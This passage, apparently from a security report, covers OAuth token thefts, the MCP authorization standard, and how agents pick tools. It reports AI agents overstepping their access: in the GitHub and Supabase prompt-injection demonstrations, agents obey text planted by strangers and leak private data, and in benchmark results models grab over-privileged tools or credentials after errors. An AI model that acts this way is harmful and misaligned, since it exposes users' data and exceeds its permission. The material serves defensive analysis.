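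An address check would not stop a thief who sent requests from inside Drift's cloud environment. The August thief had been in that environment but sent requests from other machines, and might have sent them from inside it if more customers had restricted addresses.

Tying each token to a cryptographic key prevents a thief who has only the token from using it on another machine. One method, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), requires the program that received the token to prove that it also has a matching private key. Customers cannot add DPoP on their own, because both the program and the service it connects to must support it. The protection fails if the vendor stores the key where a thief can copy it along with the token.

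Volume limits need to fit each integration. A general limit must leave room for large legitimate jobs, but a chatbot seldom needs more than a few records at a time. The thief looked up Salesforce's request limit before copying Cloudflare's cases. Alerts about large exports are useful too, although three minutes gives a person very little time to respond. An alert about the first login from an unfamiliar address would have given Cloudflare more than four days to respond.

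On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. That was 12 days after the thefts began and three days after the thief had finished taking data from Cloudflare. Cloudflare did not hear from either company until 23 August. A customer can disconnect an application at any time, but has no reason to until someone reports a problem.

Salesloft could also cancel its other OAuth tokens centrally, by changing the keys that identified Drift to outside services. It could not do this for fixed API keys, so Clari/Salesloft told customers who had connected services with them to cancel the keys themselves, one service at a time.

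Cancelling access interrupts service, which may make a vendor hesitate. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, and some integrations took longer to return. Salesforce also temporarily disconnected Salesloft's main sales product, although Mandiant found no evidence of anything beyond limited reconnaissance there. Salesloft has since reduced privileges and improved its logs, among other changes.

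### Standing tokens and one-hour tokens compared

Suppose a vendor has 700 customers and stores one standing token for each, valid until someone cancels it. A thief copies all the tokens at noon on 8 August, and the vendor cancels them at noon on 20 August. The thief can use each token for 12 days, or 288 hours. Across all customers, that is 700 × 288 = 201,600 hours of access.

Suppose each token expires an hour after the vendor receives it, and the thief cannot renew it. If the tokens' start times are spread evenly, the tokens have an average of half an hour left when they are stolen. The total falls to 700 × 0.5 = 350 hours, a reduction of more than 99.8%, even if the vendor never notices the theft.

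The data at risk may shrink much less. If each export takes about three minutes, as Cloudflare's did, a thief who copies one customer's records at a time can finish about 20 customers before the last token expires, while one who runs 35 exports at once can finish nearly all 700. Shorter-lived tokens make the attack harder to prepare, since the thief at Cloudflare spent days studying the system, but someone with a ready-made program can still do great damage in an hour.

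Short-lived tokens work much better with a volume limit. Suppose each customer's database lets an integration read at most 100 records an hour and resets the count on the hour. If the thief copies one-hour tokens at noon, they all expire by 1 p.m., so the thief can read at most 100 records from each customer.

| Tokens | Most records per customer | Most records in total |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, usable for 288 hours | 28,800 | 20,160,000 |
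| One-hour, with no renewal | 100 | 70,000 |

These figures hold only if the thief cannot renew the tokens. If the vendor keeps a refresh token beside each access token, the thief takes both and the one-hour expiry achieves little. A thief who stays inside the vendor's system can also collect each new token as it arrives.

A better design would keep refresh tokens in a separate service that issues an access token only when a customer's chatbot needs one. If 35 of the 700 customers had active chats, a thief who copied the chatbot's storage would find about 35 usable tokens. The separate service would still need strong protection, but fewer programs and employees would need access to it.

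### Later thefts and the Vercel incident

Thieves have since used the same method against other vendors. According to Okta, an attack on the customer-management company Gainsight began in late October 2025 and exposed tokens for more than 200 organizations. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the market research company Klue discovered an intrusion on 12 June 2026. The thief reached sales data belonging to Klue's customers, and *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed they were affected.

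SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift, Gainsight and Klue thefts to the criminal group ShinyHunters. Google tracks the Drift thief separately, as UNC6395, so there is stronger evidence that the thefts shared a method than that the same group committed them all.

In April 2026, an attacker got into Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, through an AI tool that Vercel had not bought. Vercel (2026) traced the incident to a break-in at the tool's maker, Context.ai. The attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems.

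Context.ai's office software let AI agents act in a user's other applications. According to the company's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the software with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this. Vercel's bulletin confirms that the attack began with Context.ai but does not discuss the permissions, and Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame.

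If Context.ai is right, Vercel could have prevented the grant by requiring an administrator to approve outside applications that ask for broad access. The employee could also have used an account with no company data. Only Context.ai could have protected its token store. It detected an intrusion in March and shut down the affected cloud environment, but realized only in April that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens.

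Inside Vercel, the attacker read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that applications use while they run and often include database passwords and API keys. Customers can mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody can read it back later, and the attacker got only variables without that mark. Vercel told affected customers to replace the exposed credentials and warned that deleting a project or account was not enough, because the stolen credentials might still work elsewhere. Vercel has since strengthened the defaults for these variables, and it closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

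## Supabase and GitHub connectors that acted on text written by outsiders

In two public demonstrations in 2025, researchers reached private data without having to steal tokens first, as the Drift thief did. They left a message where an agent would read it, and the agent used its owner's credential to fetch the data and put it where the researchers could see it.

Both demonstrations used a connector, a program that gives an agent tools for one outside service through MCP. One was for GitHub, a code host, and the other for Supabase, a database service.

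### A public issue and a private repository

A GitHub repository holds a project's code and documents. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, but only people with the owner's permission can see a private one. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a report published by the security company Invariant Labs on 26 May 2025, describes a demonstration account with a public repository for a small game and several private repositories. The account's user had linked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to GitHub's connector.

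1. A stranger opened an issue in the public repository that contained instructions for an agent.
2. The user asked the agent to look through the open issues there.
3. The agent read the planted issue and followed it, using the user's access to read the private repositories.
4. The agent opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository and included what it had found.

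The pull request made public the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Fairly simple planted text was enough to steer the model, Claude 4 Opus, which was then very new. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow". DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the attack by checking each action carefully. In this case, the user would have had to notice that the agent was accessing a private repository because of a question about a public game.

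GitHub's access checks worked at every step. The stranger could write only in the public repository, and the user was entitled to read the private ones. But one token covered both kinds of repository. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the connector works through the user's account. The agent could therefore read the stranger's text and the user's private files in the same session. If the token had covered only the public repository, an agent that obeyed the stranger would have found nothing private. In *GitHub MCP exploited*, a Hacker News discussion, a programmer called losvedir pointed out that GitHub already offered tokens limited to a single repository.

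### A support ticket and an administrative key

The security company General Analysis published the second demonstration in mid-2025, and Willison (2025) summarizes it in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the coding tool Cursor to list the latest support tickets in a Supabase database. A customer has put instructions for the agent in one ticket. The agent follows them, reads private data elsewhere in the database and writes it into a text field that the customer can see.

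Supabase databases have a safeguard called row-level security, which is meant to keep customers from seeing each other's data. A developer attaches a rule to a table, such as one that lets callers get only the rows with their own customer number. If customer 12 asks for every ticket, the database returns only customer 12's tickets. The check happens inside the database, so it works even if the app's code doesn't filter the results.

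Some programs, such as one that sends out monthly bills, need to see every row. Supabase provides an administrative role for them that bypasses the row rules. Cursor's agent used this role in the demonstration, so a customer could get everyone's data through the agent, even though querying the database directly would have shown them only their own tickets.

The agent was a confused deputy because it had the developer's access but followed the customer's instructions. Willison and Bista's rule about dropping privileges would have made the row rules effective again. After the agent read customer 12's ticket, its queries would have run as customer 12 and returned only that customer's rows. This suits an agent that handles one ticket at a time, but it would not work for a developer who wants an overview of tickets from twenty customers.

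In its reply of 16 September 2025, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, Supabase disputes that the connector "bypasses" row-level security. It argues that the rules remain in force and that the connector was operating at a higher privilege. That is a fair description of how the database works, but it makes no difference to a customer whose data leaks.

Invariant Labs and Supabase agree that the underlying problem is not a bug in a connector, and Invariant Labs adds that GitHub cannot solve it alone by patching its server. That is true of the general problem, but a connector's maker still decides which tools load by default and whether they have write access. Invariant Labs sells software for the monitoring and access control it recommends.

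### Willison's three-part test

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), published in June 2025 between the two demonstrations, set out a test for this kind of theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

| Part | GitHub demonstration | Supabase demonstration |
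|---|---|---|
| Text from a stranger | An issue in the public repository | A customer's support ticket |
| Private data | Private repositories open to the user's account | Tables open to the administrative role |
| A way out | A pull request anyone could read | A text field the customer could read |

Each of these connectors provided all three parts on its own, but the parts can also come from separate tools, such as an email account that receives text from strangers, a database that holds private data and a web browser that can send the data out. Willison warns that MCP encourages people to combine tools like this, and that the companies behind the tools cannot protect them from the combination. Ways of sending data out are easy to overlook, because even loading an image or offering the user a link can send data to whoever runs the web address.

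In its reply, Supabase credits Willison but restates the test as a model that understands instructions, tools it can call by itself, and access to private data. This version is less useful because most working agents meet all three conditions. It also leaves out text written by outsiders and a way to send data out, which an owner can often remove without making the agent useless.

The test covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete or falsify records on a stranger's instructions.

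### What each remedy would have stopped

The table applies the main remedies to the two demonstrations.

| Remedy | Part it removes | GitHub demonstration | Supabase demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The way out through this connector | Stopped | Stopped |
| One repository or project per session | Private data outside it | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Test data only | Private data | Impractical | Nothing real to steal |
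| Separate agents for reading and acting | The stranger's text, for the agent with access | Stopped if the text cannot pass between them | Same |
| Filters on incoming text | The stranger's text, unreliably | Could fail | Could fail |
| Only text from trusted contributors | The stranger's text | Stopped, but so was the task | No equivalent setting |

A read-only connector would have refused the writes that leaked the data in both demonstrations. But the model would still have read the private data, which could then have left through any other tool in the session or a link the user clicked. Supabase introduced its read-only mode because most people worried about an agent deleting or changing data. It still considers prompt injection the main concern when the mode is on. Read-only access also prevents an agent from doing much of what developers want, such as opening pull requests.

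Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, with the limit enforced by software outside the model. The software blocks any call that names a different repository from an earlier call, so an agent that has read strangers' issues in a public repository can't then open a private one. The rule has to cover searches too, because one search can return results from several repositories. It would also block some legitimate work, such as updating a public library together with the private product that uses it.

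Supabase's equivalent limits the connector to one project. That would not have stopped General Analysis, because the tickets and the private data were in the same database. Such a limit works only if it separates the text strangers can write from the data they must not read. On GitHub, the boundary between public and private repositories does this fairly well. In a customer support database, the two can be in neighboring tables or even in the same table.

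Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use a development database or masked records instead. This keeps private data out of the agent's reach. But Supabase admits that many people who build apps with AI work alone and develop directly on their production database. They are the least likely to follow the advice, and they have no security team to insist on it.

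The work can be split between two agents, one that reads the tickets without access to the rest of the database and another that queries the database without seeing the tickets' text. Supabase recommends CaMeL, a design along these lines, to people who run the whole system themselves. If the first agent sends the second a free-text summary, an instruction planted in a ticket may survive in it. Ordinary software between the agents can instead accept only fixed fields, such as a ticket number and one of five categories. An outsider could still get a ticket misfiled but would have no field in which to ask for someone else's records. The second agent also could not respond to anything the fields didn't cover.

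Supabase's connector wraps query results in a warning not to follow commands in the data. The company tested this on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and also experimented with models that look for dangerous text. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf detectors missed its attack.

Willison calls a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, because an attacker can keep trying. If each planted ticket independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 45 tickets it is about 90%, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts would need fewer tickets to reach the same odds.

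GitHub's filter has a narrower purpose. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing text that a person would not see on the page, such as invisible characters and hidden parts of code blocks. This helps because users cannot notice such text themselves, but it does not stop instructions written in visible sentences, like the one in Invariant Labs' issue. In August, GitHub (2025) announced another check, which looks for secrets such as tokens in calls that involve public repositories. It could stop an agent from publishing a password, but it would not catch other private information, such as a salary.

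GitHub's connector also has a "lockdown mode", which shows the agent issues, comments and pull requests in public repositories only if their authors have permission to change the code there. This would have kept the planted issue from the agent, but it would also have hidden every genuine bug report from outsiders, which may be what the user wanted help with. The mode does not filter code files.

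Lockdown mode had a flaw on servers that several people share. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), the server used the first user's credentials to check contributors' permissions for every later user. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that a wrong result could let outsiders' text reach the model.

### Blocking the combination

Microsoft and GitHub have built an experimental defense that lets an agent have all three parts of Willison's test but stops it from combining them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* uses Invariant Labs' attack as an example. GitHub's connector labels each result as public or private and as trusted or untrusted. The agent's software tracks these labels, so a result that draws on both an untrusted issue and a private file is labeled untrusted and private. Once a session contains both untrusted and private content, a rule outside the model prevents the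 agent from posting anything in public. Work that uses only public or only private repositories can continue uninterrupted.

This fits the GitHub case better than a permanent read-only setting because the agent loses the ability to send data out only when it has read both private data and text that an attacker may have written. It depends on correct labels, though. Microsoft describes issues in private repositories as trusted, while pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for GitHub's label definitions, treats the text of all issues as untrusted. Treating all issue text as untrusted is safer, since a colleague may paste a customer's message into a private issue, but it will block more legitimate posts or require a person to review them.

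Users have to turn the labels on. The labels also have no effect unless the agent's software checks them, and GitHub's command-line agent checks them only for some of GitHub's own tools.

### The connectors' settings in 2026

Supabase's safer settings are still optional. In a July 2026 copy of the connector's documentation, Supabase recommends read-only access and a single project. The address customers get from the dashboard includes these settings, but the sample configuration in the documentation omits both. Without a project limit, the connector can reach every project in the customer's organization. Most groups of tools are on by default, including the one that runs database commands.

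The connector's tokens allow more access than its settings suggest. Supabase's setup guide from May 2026 tells customers who register their own OAuth application to grant write access to every available scope, because the connector requires all of them. On 10 August, Supabase began offering a small group of users tokens limited to particular resources and permissions. As at Railway, the narrower tokens were unsuitable for what agents needed to do. They did not yet work with the connector, so anyone who needed a token for it had to create one with access to the whole account.

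The read-only and project limits are part of the connector's address, not the token, so an agent that finds the token in a file, as PocketOS's agent did, may be able to get around them.

Supabase has made progress on database roles. Its separate PostgREST connector is for an app's own users and was designed to follow the app's existing permissions and row rules. In June, Supabase's *Developer Update* (2026) previewed temporary database access, for which an administrator chooses a role and an expiry time. The preview is for developers, but an agent would benefit from the same limits. The main connector still works with the developer's permissions, so Supabase warns against giving it to customers. Since April, the main connector has added a notice about row-level security when an agent lists the tables, according to Supabase's release notes (2026), but the notice does not restrict what the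 agent can read.

GitHub's connector also still provides all three parts of Willison's test by default. The documentation for version 1.4.0, from June, lists tools for repositories, issues and pull requests among those that load by default (GitHub, 2026). Read-only access and lockdown mode are optional, and the filter for hidden text is on by default. GitHub advises people to grant only the necessary permissions and to use different tokens for different projects. Invariant Labs' attack would have failed if the public and private repositories had separate tokens and the agent had only one of them.

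Users can also choose individual tools. GitHub promotes this mainly as a way to save space in the model's context window. Loading three to ten common tools instead of the default groups saves about 60–90% of the space taken by tool descriptions. A user who saves space by loading only the tools for reading files and pull requests also removes the connector's ability to publish anything. In January, GitHub began hiding tools that a token lacks permission to use (GitHub, 2026). This shortens the list but adds little protection, because GitHub would have refused those calls anyway.

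### Later demonstrations and real attacks

In July 2026 the security company Noma showed the same weakness in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer feature that runs agents automatically. Levi reports in *GitLost* that a stranger could post an issue in an organization's public repository and get data from its private ones. Cross (2026) reports in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that the agents had read access across the organization and posted the data as public comments. A new issue can start a workflow automatically, so there may be no user present to reject a suspicious call. GitHub had described this danger in the feature's documentation in March and presented lockdown mode as protection.

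Noma's attack was one of several that month. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four research teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days, including through Anthropic's browser extension and an agent's stored memory. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were also developing tools to plant instructions for agents.

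There is still little evidence of real thefts by this route. Supabase stated in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through its connector. A year later, Cross found no confirmed case of attackers using Noma's method. The closest real case is the tampered Cline update that installed OpenClaw. Krebs on Security traces that attack to a prompt injection in a GitHub issue, which an automated agent on Cline's own repository had read. Like Invariant Labs' demonstration, the attack began with an issue that any stranger could open, but the attacker used it to distribute software rather than to copy private files.

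## How the Model Context Protocol grants access to tools

Invariant Labs' attack worked because one GitHub token covered both a public repository and the user's private ones. MCP, the standard behind that connector, sets rules for how an agent obtains a token and where the token works. The current version is 2026-07-28, named for its release date. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the login procedure, and *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds security requirements. Both build on OAuth.

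Three programs take part in granting access. The MCP server is the connector that offers tools, such as those for a company's file store. The client is the part of the agent's software that calls those tools. The authorization server, or login service, checks who the user is and issues tokens. The MCP server and the login service may belong to the same company or to different ones.

### One connection, step by step

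*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user wants the third-quarter board deck from the company's file store. The assistant has never connected to this store.

1. The assistant asks for the deck without a token. The file store refuses and points to a document that lists the login services it trusts. It should also state which scope the request needs, in this case permission to read files.
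2. The assistant picks a login service from the list and looks up where to send the user and which security features the service supports.
3. The assistant identifies itself to the login service. If the two have no earlier arrangement, it can give a web address where the service will find a description of the assistant.
4. The assistant opens the login page in the user's browser. Its request names the file store as the server the token is for and lists the scopes it wants. The user logs in and approves.
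5. The login service sends the browser to the assistant's return address with a temporary code. The assistant checks which login service the reply came from, then exchanges the code for a token.
6. The assistant asks for the deck again, this time with the token. The file store checks that the token is valid, that it is meant for the file store and that it covers reading the deck. It repeats these checks on every later request.
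7. Suppose the user then wants an old draft deleted. The file store refuses, because the token covers only reading, and names the missing scope. The assistant goes back to the login service to request it, and the user may have to approve again.

The temporary code in step 5 passes through the browser, where an attacker might intercept it. A safeguard called PKCE makes an intercepted code useless. The assistant invents a secret, sends the login service a scrambled version of it in step 4, and reveals the original only when it exchanges the code for a token. The login service issues the token only if the two match.

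Dissanayaka describes the token as authority on loan, because the user can withdraw it. Under the Model Context Protocol, login services should issue short-lived tokens, but they may also issue refresh tokens, which give the kind of standing access that the Drift thief stole. An app on a user's computer cannot reliably keep a secret, so the login service must replace the app's refresh token after each use.

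### What each rule prevents

A company's file store and an outside travel-booking server may trust the same login service. If a token worked at both, whoever ran the travel server could take the token the assistant sent there and use it to read the company's files. Dissanayaka considers this kind of token misuse the most common exploit in production. To prevent it, MCP requires the assistant to name the intended server when it requests a token, and each server to reject tokens meant for another. The rule works best when the login service records the intended server in the token, which some services may not be able to do.

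A server also must not pass the assistant's token to another service. If the file store relies on a separate search service, it must get its own token for that service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the guidance that accompanies the specification, warns that forwarded tokens can make the search service's logs attribute requests to the wrong program, which makes an investigation harder. If a server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token could also copy data through that server.

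The return address in step 5 has to match the registered one exactly, because the login service sends the code to that address. Suppose the assistant's maker registers one page on its website, but the login service accepts any page on the site. If customers can publish pages there too, a customer could receive a code meant for the assistant.

An MCP server needs a user's consent for each client when it connects many assistants to one outside service, such as a mail provider. The provider treats all of them as a single program, the MCP server, and may skip its consent page once the user has approved that program. A user who approved a trusted assistant could later click a link and give a stranger's program access to the same mailbox without being asked. The MCP server would then be a confused deputy, because it would use an approval the user gave for a different client. To prevent this, the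 server must show its own consent page for each new client, with the client's name, the scopes and the return address.

Small initial scopes limit the damage from a leak. The guidance gives the example of a token that leaks through a log. The token grants access to files, databases and administration because the server listed every scope it had and the client requested them all. A token for reading files would have exposed only files. It would also be easier to cancel, since cancelling an all-purpose token interrupts everything the agent does. Some users also refuse access altogether when they see a long list of permissions.

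The check on the login service's identity in step 5 protects assistants that deal with many login services. If one of them is malicious, it could get the assistant to hand over a code that an honest service had issued. The check prevents this only if the honest service includes its name in the reply, which MCP recommends but does not yet require.

### What changed from the 2025 versions

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one machine, and its makers added login rules as people moved servers onto the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the protocol's versions up to November 2025. That month's version added gradual scope requests, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) covers the latest version.

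| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No login requirements for remote servers |
| 2025-03-26 | OAuth becomes the framework for logins over the web |
| 2025-06-18 | Servers tell clients where to log in; each token is for one server |
| 2025-11-25 | Clients can request scopes gradually, and preferably identify themselves by a web address |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients check which login service replied, and keep each service's credentials separate |

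The 2026 version also discourages dynamic client registration, in which any program can sign itself up with a login service. Dissanayaka notes that the service then has to store a record for every program that ever signs up. Older login services can keep using this method for at least twelve months. Identifying programs by web address avoids those records but cannot prove which program on the user's computer will receive the code. A malicious program there might pose as a well-known assistant, so the login page must show the name of the machine or website in the return address.

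The new version removes sessions, which let a server recognize a returning client by an identifier. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping cart, now gives the client a reference to send back. Servers must not treat that reference as proof of identity, because anyone who guessed it could then open another person's cart.

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six authorization changes and notes that OAuth users had known the underlying ideas for years. MCP therefore relies on long-established methods, and the main uncertainty is whether developers apply them correctly.

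### What a valid token leaves open

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server with no login can still comply with the standard. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concludes that secure defaults will require careful implementation and clearer specifications.

The login procedure also applies only to servers that clients reach over the web. Many local servers are programs that the agent's software starts on the user's machine, and these are supposed to take their credentials from the machine's settings. The user may never see a consent page for those credentials, which can be as broad and long-lived as the token PocketOS's agent found.

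The standard explains how to request a scope but lets each server's maker decide which scopes exist, so they can be as coarse as ordinary OAuth scopes. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps that use Google's OAuth and found that most requested unrestricted read and write access to a resource but needed only a small part of the data. The researchers inferred each app's needs from its description, so the finding is approximate.

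If a server does not state which scope a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. The reason given in the Model Context Protocol guidance is that a general-purpose client cannot judge which scopes it needs, and that the user and the login service can decide during consent. That is reasonable if the list is short, but the guidance also describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. Users who want the assistant to work will probably approve the whole list.

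Scopes also accumulate. When the assistant requests permission to delete the old draft, it should request its earlier scopes again to keep them. The procedure has no step for giving up the new scope after the deletion. By the end of a long task, a token may cover everything any step needed, unless the client starts again with fewer scopes.

Even a valid token with narrow permissions doesn't show whether a particular call serves the user's task, as with the calendar assistant in the first section. Surapani and colleagues propose that software check two records at each call: who passed authority to whom, and where the content that prompted the call came from. An MCP token contains some of the information needed for the first record but none for the second.

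Dissanayaka similarly points out that a user consents once, but the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never imagined. A request for more access is a natural time to check what the user wants, unless the user or the agent's software approves it automatically.

### How many public servers require a login

The best survey is by Zhou and colleagues, who published it in May 2026. They used two search engines for internet-connected machines to collect 28,715 addresses that looked like MCP servers, sent each one an opening message, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid MCP reply. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of these and found one mistake.

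Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% offered their tools with no login, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or key. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database intended for internal use. Anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and street addresses. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many open servers they examined, so their survey cannot show how common such cases are.

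Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that required a login through OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The researchers chose only servers that supported this kind of registration and that they could test from start to finish, so the results may not hold for other OAuth servers. They still support the decision to phase out dynamic client registration.

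Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. On 24 November 2026, they contacted a random sample of 1,000 servers from MCP's official registry. Of these, 549 completed an opening exchange without credentials, 275 required a login, and the rest were unreachable or gave unclear replies. The 549 are not comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%, because completing an opening exchange does not prove that a server's tools will run without a login. Of the 149 servers that supported the 2026 version, 108 supplied a list of their tools on request, but the researchers did not run any of the tools.

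The same data suggest that the newer rules will take time to spread. Of the 549 servers, 400 showed support only for older versions of MCP. Of the 523 that answered the older kind of opening message, 120 replied with a version from before June 2025, when MCP began requiring servers to check whom a token is for. Some owners of those 120 servers may have added the check anyway.

Other counts measure different things. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth, but some of those required a fixed key or token. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 but did not report how many required a login. Tool names suggested that 1,056 offered database queries and 687 offered control of the underlying system. Censys did not run the tools, and it expects some of the servers to be decoys or test installations.

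Whether a server has a login may depend more on where it runs than on who built it. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports that in June 2025, 53 of 56 reachable servers on the hosting platform Smithery required a login, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. The sample is small, and careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery. Still, Smithery puts a login in front of the servers it hosts, so their developers do not have to add one. The default also mattered in Langflow, where automatic login had the opposite effect.

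Sohail also points out that requiring a login prevents outsiders from inspecting a server's tool descriptions for planted instructions, so a company may have to obtain credentials before it can check whether the server is safe to use.

### Railway's move to narrower tokens

Railway's MCP server, which Abdelwahab recommended after the PocketOS deletion, uses a browser login and short-lived tokens for selected projects.

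Tying each token to one server could add another protection. If Railway's API also rejects tokens meant for other services, a token for the MCP server should work only there. An agent that found such a token, as PocketOS's agent found the domain token, could then use only the tools on the MCP server's fixed list.

Project limits alone would not separate permission to manage a live service's domains from permission to delete its database. To do that, Railway would need scopes for individual operations.

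### The user's access or the agent's own

The assistant that fetched the board deck used access its user had delegated. MCP also allows an agent to act on its own behalf, with credentials that an organization gives it.

| | User's delegated access | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The user's, narrowed by the token's scopes | Those an administrator gives the agent |
| Approval | The user, when connecting the agent | An administrator, in advance |
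| Suitable work | Fetching a person's documents or managing their calendar | Scheduled jobs and shared services with no user present |
| Main danger | The agent can reach private data the task doesn't need | Users may get access through the agent that they lack themselves |

Delegated access suits an agent that works for one person at a time and should never see more than that person can. Suppose ten employees share a calendar assistant. With delegated tokens, the calendar service gives the assistant only the current user's appointments. If the assistant had one identity that could read all ten calendars, its own software would have to keep them separate, and a mistake could show one employee's medical appointment to another. Supabase's administrative role created this kind of risk for customers' data.

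An agent that releases unused meeting rooms every night is better run under its own identity than under an employee's. If it used the token of the employee who set it up, it might be able to read that person's private appointments, and it could stop working when the employee left. The logs would also attribute its actions to the employee. With its own identity, it needs access only to the room calendars.

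Under the Model Context Protocol specification, an agent that lacks a scope should normally request it when acting for a user, but may stop when acting for itself. Stopping is usually the right choice for a job that runs overnight, when nobody is there to judge the request.

A combined approach lets the service identify both the user and the agent. Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization* describes an agent that keeps its own identity while using a limited part of a user's authority. A calendar service could then let an employee delete meetings but block the assistant from deleting them on the employee's behalf, and its logs would name both. This suits shared agents that handle sensitive data, but every service involved has to support it.

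Some agents switch between delegated access and their own. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) warns that current systems struggle to track which kind of access an agent is using. It draws on a paper about identity for AI agents from the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops login standards. Suppose an employee's token cannot open the payroll calendar, so the assistant tries again with its own broader credentials and succeeds. The employee now has information that the calendar service had correctly refused to provide. To prevent this, the software that holds the credentials should fix which credential a task may use before the model starts work.

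## Experiments on choosing and enforcing smaller permissions

Even when a narrow token limits what an agent may do, the agent often has several tools that would complete a task, and some use much more access than others. Researchers have tested whether models choose the less powerful tool on their own, and whether software outside the model can enforce smaller permissions.

### Do models choose the less powerful tool?

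In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on ToolPrivBench, their set of 544 scenarios. Each scenario has one task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three are ordinary tools, and three have more power than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. The more powerful ones include a tool that writes directly to the database and one that uses master credentials to update every company directory.

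The agent has up to five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call works. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

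Errors caused much of the excess use of powerful tools. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool too early in 53 scenarios. It did so as its first choice in only 5 of them, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The agent at PocketOS also turned to a more powerful credential after it hit an obstacle.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably teach it to use less access. Yang and colleagues applied one such method, AgentAlign, to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a separate test of harmful requests fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B improved greatly on harmful requests but only slightly on tool choice.

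Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues rewarded models for finishing with ordinary tools and penalized them for escalating early. This was a large improvement, but Qwen3-8B still took unnecessary power in 27.0% of scenarios. Its scores on tests of general ability barely fell.

The scenarios are simpler than real permissions in one respect, because reviewers discarded any case where it was unclear which tools were more powerful. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task may have two smallest sufficient permissions, neither of which contains the other. Suppose an assistant needs today's appointments from one calendar. One permission covers that calendar for the whole year, and another covers every calendar for today. If the service offers nothing narrower, the rule "choose the least access" does not determine which one to use.

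### Does it help to label the tools?

A model may choose badly because nobody has told it which tools are powerful. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios on eight models to find out. They compared five conditions:

- **No help:** the original tool descriptions and a general instruction to choose a suitable tool.
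- **Labels:** a note on each tool with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10.
- **Instruction:** a direction to use the least privilege necessary, and to retry at the same level before escalating.
- **Both:** the labels and the instruction.
- **Control:** a note of similar length giving each tool's typical response time.

The first four columns of figures show how often each model used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. The last two show how often it completed the task without using any powerful tool.

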